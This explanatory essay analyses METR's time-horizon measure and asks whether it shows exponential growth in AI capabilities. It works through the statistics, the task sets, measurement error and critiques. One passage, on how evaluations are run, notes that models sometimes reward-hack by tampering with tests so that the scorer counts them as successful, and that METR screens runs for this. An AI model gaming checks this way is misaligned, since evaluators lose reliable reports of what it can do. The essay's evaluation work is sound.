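# Is exponential growth in language-model capabilities established beyond METR's time horizon?

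## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Exponential growth in AI capabilities means that language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, improve by the same multiple in every equal stretch of time. The evidence people usually give for it is one chart, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published in March 2025 and kept updating as companies released new models. The chart plots the time horizon of frontier models, the most capable models available at the time, against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled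 about every seven months since 2019.

Retellings tend to broaden that finding. Fox's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, starts with AI's ability to solve complex software tasks but concludes, without limiting the claim to software, that "benchmarks show AI capabilities to progress at an exponential rate". Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) goes further and credits METR with the finding that AI "is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR found a doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, which doesn't establish that AI is twice as good overall. METR has itself narrowed its wording, and the version of its paper published at the NeurIPS conference is titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

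Researchers, investors, forecasters and campaigners all use METR's chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". One of the group's methods, as it explained in a reply to a critic, extends METR's trend to the point where AI can do any coding task that the best engineers at a leading AI company can do. The group later moved one member's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it switched to METR's revised task set of January 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity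 of AI time horizons*, write that the chart helped set off advocacy for slowing AI development, and they name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

### What exponential growth is

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant proportional rate: in each period it adds a fixed fraction of whatever was there at the start of the period. It then always takes the same time to double, however large it has become. Call that doubling time *d*. A quantity that starts at *x*₀ will, after a time *t*, have reached

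*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*)

Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives log₂ *x*(*t*) = log₂ *x*₀ + *t*/*d*, which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*d*. Exponential growth therefore looks straight on a logarithmic axis, which gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. On an ordinary axis the same points stay near the bottom for years and then rise steeply, and many other curves look much the same. When Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, told the New York Times that her group had not expected "such a straight line", she meant a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

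To turn a doubling time in months into growth per year, raise 2 to the power 12/*d*. Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to grow from 50 minutes to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | about 54 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | about 31 months |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold | about 28 months |

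The last column extrapolates from the time horizon that Kwa and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, to their figure for a month of working hours. With a seven-month doubling time, a frontier model reaches that horizon in the second half of 2029, within their extrapolated range of late 2028 to early 2031. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it does so in mid-2027.

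People cite both rates. The original paper said that growth might have sped up in 2024, and by spring 2026 The Star was reporting a recent doubling time of three to four months. The popular version of the claim tends to overlook that exponential growth requires a constant doubling time, though not a short one (a debt that doubles every thirty years grows exponentially). If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. Someone who cites the chart as proof of both exponential growth and acceleration therefore has to mean something more specific, such as one exponential up to 2024 and a steeper one since.

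### Why a test score cannot show it

Before METR's chart, researchers mostly tracked progress by scores on individual benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the usual score is the percentage a model gets right. A percentage cannot keep doubling, since a model that scores 15% can double its score to 30% and then to 60%, but not again. As scores approach 100%, the curve must flatten, however fast the underlying ability is growing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to the record of best scores on each of several benchmarks. It does not fit an exponential, which is sensible for scores that cannot exceed 100%.

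Converting a score *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), removes the ceiling at 100%. A score of 50% becomes 1, 90% becomes 9 and 99% becomes 99. A score that climbs from 0 to 100% along a logistic curve grows exactly exponentially when expressed as odds. The same test results can therefore form an S-curve or an exponential, depending on the unit, so METR's choice of unit needs checking too.

In practice, percentages stop being useful when a benchmark saturates, meaning that models solve so much of it that it no longer separates them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* proposes measuring saturation by the standard deviation of scores among models from around the same date. When that spread falls towards zero, the benchmark has saturated. The easy questions stop being informative first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls the result a treadmill, because people have to keep writing harder tests as models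 improve. Few people can write them, because they have to work near the limit of human ability in the subject and still produce questions with answers that a grader can check.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that models have mastered the material in a saturated benchmark. Older benchmarks are more saturated than newer ones, and keeping the test questions private does not reliably reduce saturation once age is taken into account. The paper attributes this to developers tuning their models to a familiar format over time, which narrows the visible gaps between the top models even where none has mastered the material. A flat line at the top of a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that progress has stopped or that the underlying problem is solved.

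Replacing a benchmark with a harder one starts a new record of scores that isn't connected to the old one. Kwa and colleagues point out that benchmark makers often choose questions because current models fail them, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did, and that no common scale linked the tests suited to a weak model such as GPT-2 (2019) with those suited to a strong one such as o1 (2024). Models had also begun to be used as AI agents. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again, for minutes or hours, without a person stepping in. An exam score is a poor guide to how large a task an agent can complete.

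Researchers have therefore looked for measures with no maximum. METR chose human working time, which has no upper limit. The research group Epoch AI instead combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian note that this index can draw on far more tests than METR does but is harder to interpret.

An open-ended scale still needs tasks long enough to measure the most capable models, and METR ran short of them. Since May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page that hosts the chart, has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. As an example of the uncertainty, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.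 In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still mentioned the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Three claims under one sentence

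"AI capabilities are growing exponentially" can mean that some measured quantity has grown exponentially over some period (the measurement claim), that capability in general has grown this way (the general claim), or that the growth will continue (the forecast). People switch between these claims within a paragraph, but good evidence for one may be nearly useless for the others.

The measurement claim is the most modest, and ordinary data can settle it. The test requires a series of measurements on a single scale, covering many doublings, with errors small enough that a straight line on the logarithmic axis clearly fits better than the alternatives. For software tasks the series is fairly long. The time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to roughly 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in early 2026, which is more than seven doublings. Nguyen and Fithian, who recalculated the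 time horizons with their own statistical models, stress that release dates play no part in the estimates, so the exponential pattern over time is "entirely empirical". They criticise much about the chart but do not dispute that pattern.

METR's chart, even if accurate, is not enough to establish the general claim. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists as an important limitation that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research. On the chart's page, METR warns that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours. It expects time horizons across economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The general claim therefore needs the same pattern in other fields and in measures that other people have built using different methods. Ideally, the pattern would also appear in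 real work, because, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses, benchmark performance is not the same as capability.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that talk of exponential improvement requires an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. Every available measure captures something related to capability, but the relation may be badly distorted. If Lewis is right, "capability has doubled" is undefined rather than false, and the most anyone could establish is a weaker but testable general claim, that many different open-ended measures have each grown exponentially in their own units.

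If even the weaker version fails, the most likely reason is how companies now train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Since late 2024, companies have used this method to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's early example o1 did. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. METR's original tasks were all of this type, so the chart may track the work that current training improves fastest.

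METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

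A field can lag far behind software and still improve at the same proportional rate. On a logarithmic chart, it would appear as a lower line with the same slope. Testing the general claim therefore requires the slope in each field, which a low score on one date does not give. The evaluation-design task comes closer, because METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings show progress, but they are verbal and have no doubling time, so they cannot show whether the progress was exponential.

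The forecast needs yet another kind of evidence, because a good fit to past data is compatible with very different futures. METR says it does not fit a logistic curve because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling wildly. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, lasted more than fifty years, but its first six years of data could not have guaranteed that. Anyone arguing for continued growth has to explain what has been driving the doublings and why there is more of it to come, and the argument should hold up when tested with predictions written down in advance.

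Cotra made one such prediction in January 2026. She calculated that the long-run trend implied a best time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and set her own median guess higher, at 24 hours, in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 came in at 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model, and by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. Growth seemed to have outpaced the seven-month exponential, but this doesn't clearly refute the trend, because the interval around the new estimate reached almost down to the old one.

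## Measuring the time horizon and fitting its trend

METR infers each model's time horizon from which tasks the model completed and how long people took to do the same tasks. It then plots these estimates against the models' release dates and fits a line through them. The exponential appears only in this second step, so the estimates and the trend can be wrong in different ways.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

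Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert eight hours. METR wrote the other 66 tasks because even the shortest HCAST tasks were too long for measuring models from before 2023. These "software atomic actions" are single decisions that take one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

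The paper gives examples from across the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for 30 times, by writing custom code for graphics chips |

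Each task comes with instructions, any starting files, and a program that scores the result. Where the score is on a scale rather than pass or fail, METR sets a threshold for success. It keeps most of the tasks private so that companies don't train models on them. METR wrote the short tasks before seeing any model attempt them, and most HCAST tasks were designed to be realistic rather than as hard as possible for current AI. Choosing tasks because one year's models failed them would distort the trend by making those models look weak compared with earlier and later ones.

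To measure the human time of a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and work as fast as they can. The original paper used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Many attempts failed (on HCAST, 286 of 558 succeeded), and METR uses only the successful ones.

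METR combines the times from successful attempts by taking their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Taking the geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the times, which suits a method that counts in doublings. It also keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

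Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's enlarged task set of January 2026 and put the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements of human completion time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times could change individual models' horizons considerably but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

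### Running the model

A model needs connecting software, called a scaffold, to work as an agent. METR tests scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and picks one. It then runs the model six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process.

That makes roughly a thousand runs, which could in theory finish in a day. But the evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff have to look for reward hacks. In a reward hack, a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the test. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

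The result is a table showing how long each task takes a human and the outcome of each run. The calculation does not use the time the model took.

### From successes and failures to one number

For each model METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time of a task:

*p*(*t*) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the task's human time and *p*(*t*) is the predicted probability that the model completes it. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameters *h* and β describe the model, and logistic regression finds the values that make its observed successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, with each doubling of a task's length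 dividing the odds of success by e^β.

Many of METR's tasks belong to families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. To keep large families from dominating the results, METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

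In its simple form, the method treats all runs as independent. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", though that doesn't mean the curves are wrong. They also tested a version, first tried in a METR research note, that gives every model the same β. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's version did on eleven of their twelve measures.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. METR originally put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. With an illustrative β of 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and the curve gives these predictions:

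| Human time of the task | Compared with the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | one eighth | 86% |
| 34 minutes | one quarter | 77% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | half | 65% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | equal | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | twice | 35% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | four times | 23% |
| 18 hours 16 minutes | eight times | 14% |

A task of 9 hours 8 minutes is two doublings longer than the horizon, so log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* is −2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is 0.23. The predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so GPT-5 should sometimes finish a task that would take a person more than a working day, and it should fail about one time in seven on tasks of a quarter of an hour.

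The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by a β of 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, a factor of about five, so GPT-5's 80% horizon should be about 28 minutes. METR reported 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and that figure implies a β of about 0.56 for this model. Kwa and colleagues likewise found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones.

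At 99% reliability the factor is about 200, which reduces GPT-5's horizon to about 40 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

If β is about the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two grow at the same rate and form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. The 80% horizon then trails the 50% horizon by 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months if horizons double every seven months. Raising models' success rate on a single task from 20% to 80% takes 4.6 doublings, or about 32 months at the same rate.

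### What a two-hour horizon means

A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could always complete half of them and never the others, or it could have an even chance on each one. METR says actual performance is between these extremes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Giving it several attempts would therefore help with some two-hour tasks but not others.

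The hours in a time horizon are how long a task takes a person, although people often take them to mean how long a model can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can write code in one go and have less to look up, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task well before two hours are up. An agent could also run for days without finishing anything hard. Doing many separate tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon either, since METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

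An eight-hour horizon would not mean that a model could do a day of someone's job. The people METR times are new to the problem, like a freelancer or a new hire, and an employee who already knows the code might need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited or the situation changes during the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their performance on the messier half improved at a similar pace, which matters more for a claim about growth.

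### Fitting the line

The second half of the procedure is ordinary linear regression. METR takes the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon and fits a straight line against release date:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *bD*

Here *D* is the release date, *a* fixes the height of the line, and the doubling time is 1/*b*.

Kwa and colleagues applied this to models released from 2019 to early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at around 50 minutes. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubled about ten times over those six years, so the fitted line starts at two or three seconds, which is why METR needed tasks lasting only seconds. The line has an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. This is strong evidence of a sustained rise, but weaker evidence that the rate was constant, because a straight line fitted over ten doublings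 would also get a very high R² if the trend curved slightly.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the task families, tasks and runs, and redoes the whole calculation on each sample. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. For the original task set, with models added up to late 2025, the interval around the doubling time was 162 to 223 days, or about 5.3 to 7.3 months.

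Kwa and colleagues also repeated the fit without the very short tasks. The growth rate for 2023 to 2025 came within 11% of the rate for the whole period, so the short tasks, which METR wrote specially, did not create the trend. An error that changed all the human times by the same factor would not affect the growth rate either. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would lower the line by 3.3 doublings, and the trend would reach any milestone about two years later.

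### The revision of January 2026

By the end of 2025 the best models were completing most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and changed the description or the human time of 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks with human times of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, so the other times are estimates.

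The revision, known as TH1.1, also moved the tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute. On the tasks both versions shared, the new software made only a modest difference. The new tasks mattered more, at least for the recent part of the trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, old task set | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Yearly growth under TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
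| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The agreement in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because both columns use the same horizons for the earliest models. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and kept their old horizons in the long-run fit.

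METR could compare new estimates with old ones for the period since 2023, and the line became steeper because the estimates fell for early models and rose for later ones. The horizon of GPT-4's first version fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of its November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones, with the same models and dates. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it concedes that it had no strict rule for choosing them.

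If growth followed a single exponential, the doubling time would be about the same whichever year the fit began. In both of the table's task sets, it gets shorter the later the fit begins. The last row relies on few models and METR gives no interval for it, so the 17-fold figure deserves little weight by itself. But the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, entirely below the long-run figure of 196 days. A quoted doubling time should therefore state which years it covers. Newsroom America, for example, attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot. That is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023, but the original paper reported seven months.

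### Running out of long tasks

TH1.1's new tasks lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Within weeks, after METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the uncertainty was as large as before. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

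METR then found a mistake in its fitting's regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction, made on 3 March, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Recent models were affected more because they solve most of the set, so their 50% points lie near the longest tasks, where there are few tasks to constrain the curve and small changes in method can move the estimate a long way.

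The corrected time horizon for Opus 4.6 is estimated at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, equivalent to just over two years of frontier progress at the original rate. The interval for Opus 4.5 spanned about two doublings. Most of the extra width is on the upper side, because the task set has too few very long tasks to show where a strong model starts to fail.

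Cotra preferred to look at the raw results. She counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Those results leave little doubt that it could do work of this length, whatever its exact horizon.

The task set reached its limit in May. On the 8th, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a measured time horizon beyond 16 hours, and warned that measurements in that range are unreliable. METR also leaves models beyond 16 hours out of its trend line, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, does the same when it projects METR's data forward. The rule is a sensible guard against noise, but it removes models because they scored highly, so it tends to make recent growth look slower than it was.

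### Longer tasks and a shorter doubling time

METR's next task set, TH2, came out on 20 November 2026 with the report by Kinniment and colleagues. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the older set. According to a summary on the news aggregator Digg, the longest would take a person about 200 hours. Timing people on tasks that long is very expensive. Four attempts at one 200-hour task would take 800 hours, nearly a third of all the human work behind the March 2025 paper. So the longest times in TH2 are probably mostly estimates, as they were in TH1.1.

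Press reports of the result give a doubling time of 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, adds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The two figures are consistent. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon to 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, and at most 21 months separate that model from GPT-6 Astra, so the average doubling time was no more than about 3.8 months. At the original seven-month rate, a 40-hour horizon would have arrived in the spring of 2028.

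In January 2026, Cotra gave only a one-in-five chance that the best horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Opus 4.6, she was guessing more than 100 hours. A horizon of one working week in November is at the top of her first range and well below her second guess, although her forecasts were for tasks like those in the older set.

The Digg summary gives an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months around the new doubling time. This corresponds to a very wide range of yearly growth, as the table below shows. The last two columns start from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and assume that growth continues at the same rate.

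| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A working month (167 hours) | A working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | about 50-fold | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | summer 2027 | summer 2028 |
| 4.9 months | about 5-fold | September 2027 | early 2029 |

The uncertainty is therefore tenfold after one year, and it compounds after that. But the slow end of the interval is still faster than the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Kwa and colleagues found, and all three rows reach a one-month horizon before late 2028, the start of their paper's range of dates, which ends in early 2031.

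The last column extrapolates well beyond what METR can currently measure, since a working year is ten times as long as the longest task reported for TH2. Estimates from TH2 may soon become unreliable too. The longest of the original HCAST tasks took about 30 hours, and METR stopped trusting its estimates at 16 hours, roughly half that. If TH2 also becomes unreliable at half its maximum, about 100 hours, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best models would reach that point in the spring of 2027.

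## Checking how much error the trend can carry

Time horizons can be badly wrong even when the doubling time is right, because multiplying every human time by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects some models more than others. This can happen if the human times are less accurate for long tasks, which matter most for recent models, or if something else about the test differs between older and newer models.

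### Errors that move the line and errors that bend it

Suppose four imaginary models are released 14 months apart, each with four times the time horizon of the one before, so the true doubling time is seven months. The table shows what a tester would measure after making two different mistakes.

| Release | True horizon | Measured, with every human time twice too long | Measured, with only times above 30 minutes twice too long |
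|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Month 14 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Month 28 | 16 minutes | 32 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Month 42 | 64 minutes | 128 minutes | 128 minutes |
| Doubling time, whole period | 7 months | 7 months | about 6 months |
| Doubling time, last 14 months | 7 months | 7 months | 4.7 months |

Overstating only the long task times shortens the estimated overall doubling time by about a month and creates a false acceleration in the last 14 months.

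Kwa and colleagues' trend covers about ten doublings, from a few seconds to 50 minutes. Suppose the human completion times were right for the shortest tasks but three times too long at around 50 minutes. The true rise would then be 8.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be 8.3 months instead of seven. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, argues more generally in METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons that even an error that grows with task length should not change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000.

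A short stretch of the trend has far less room for error. On METR's revised task set, TH1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every four months or slightly less. If the human times near five hours were three times too long relative to those near one hour, the true rise would be only 0.8 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 11 months. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR has no measured human times for most of its longer tasks, so a consistent error in its estimates could lead it to misjudge how much growth sped up in 2025.

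### A handful of tasks at the frontier

In a 2025 post that Nguyen and Fithian cite, the critic shash42 pointed out that frontier models' time horizons rose that year through the range of one to four hours, where METR's original set had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was just under an hour because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours. By shash42's count, that range had six tasks, most of them cybersecurity puzzles, which Anthropic may have avoided training on for safety reasons.

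These few tasks matter because, as *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains, a model's confidence interval depends mostly on tasks of the length it completes about half the time. Hundreds of one-minute tasks give almost no information about whether a strong model's horizon is five hours or ten. Kwa puts the usual uncertainty at a factor of about two in each direction, and says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

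This error affects the trend less than it affects individual horizons. All the models attempt the same tasks, so a selection that happens to be easy lengthens several horizons at once, and comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizons themselves. A twofold error in the last model's horizon is only one doubling out of ten in the original series, but it is a much larger share of the growth since 2024.

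Failures on short tasks can still inflate a long horizon. Barry, who studied the modelling assumptions for METR in March 2026, changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The original logistic curve had a gentler slope because it had to fit Opus 4.6's failures on a few very easy tasks, and that slope moved its 50% point towards longer tasks.

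shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve itself creates the exponential. The argument was that METR's trend reappears if one ignores which tasks a model solved and calculates its horizon from overall accuracy alone, with the same slope for every model. That does show how closely the horizon follows ordinary accuracy once the human times are fixed. But it doesn't explain a straight line against release dates, which play no part in the calculation. A model that solves one more long task gets a longer horizon, and whether that keeps it on the line depends on when its developer released it. Nor does the trend need this particular curve. Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the results, and the reasonable ones changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. Most other models moved less.

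### Human times that nobody measured

METR estimated, rather than measured, how long humans take to complete 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, but it did so for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Errors in the estimates therefore mainly affect the time horizons of the newest models. Cotra gave this as one of her reasons for not taking the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) describes a task-length estimate with a rather informal origin. The contributor, who writes as abstractapplic, designed a task that none of METR's contractors completed. METR's main evidence for its length was the number of hours reported by a playtester, whom abstractapplic had to recruit. abstractapplic vouches for the playtester's honesty and their own, but both earned more if the reported number was higher.

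Barry checked the estimates against tasks that also had successful timed attempts. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the task's apparent true length. A single timed attempt was not much better, with 80% within a factor of three. Averaging four successful attempts would shrink the factor to about 1.6, but most of the longest tasks have no successful attempts to average.

Random errors in task times do not cancel out at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include more than their share of overestimates, just as the top scorers on a multiple-choice exam include more than their share of lucky guessers. A model that solves those tasks gets credit for longer work than it did.

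Barry tested how much this matters by adding further random errors to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating backwards to times with no error. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% and made little difference for models older than Opus 4.5. The method is shaky because it extrapolates beyond the available data, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for frontier models. The table lists this correction with the other changes.

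| Treatment of Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Human times capped at eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these are within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is only barely inside it. They all lower the horizon of Opus 4.6, generally by more than they lower the horizons of older models, so they flatten the trend leading up to it. On METR's figures, the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in about a year, doubling every 3.3 months. Over the same period, the doubling time is about four months with either the correction for human times or the private tasks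 alone, and about five with both. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and another pair would give a different rate. Still, even the most pessimistic row in the table gives a doubling time shorter than the original seven months.

### The people METR timed

Nathan Witkin's critique in Transformer is mostly about the contractors. HCAST supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute, and METR recruited 140 people for it, mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin calculates that the original set had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task, many by the same people. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, so a slow worker earned more. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus.

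The contractors were also new to the work. When METR had people fix problems in its own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. Witkin concludes that the human times are almost certainly too long, and METR agrees that they probably are.

If the recorded human times were all too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Witkin argues that the times for long tasks are more inflated, because a very short task can't get much shorter, whereas a specialist might finish a long one in a fraction of the recorded time. Timing people better matched to the tasks would then narrow the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time.

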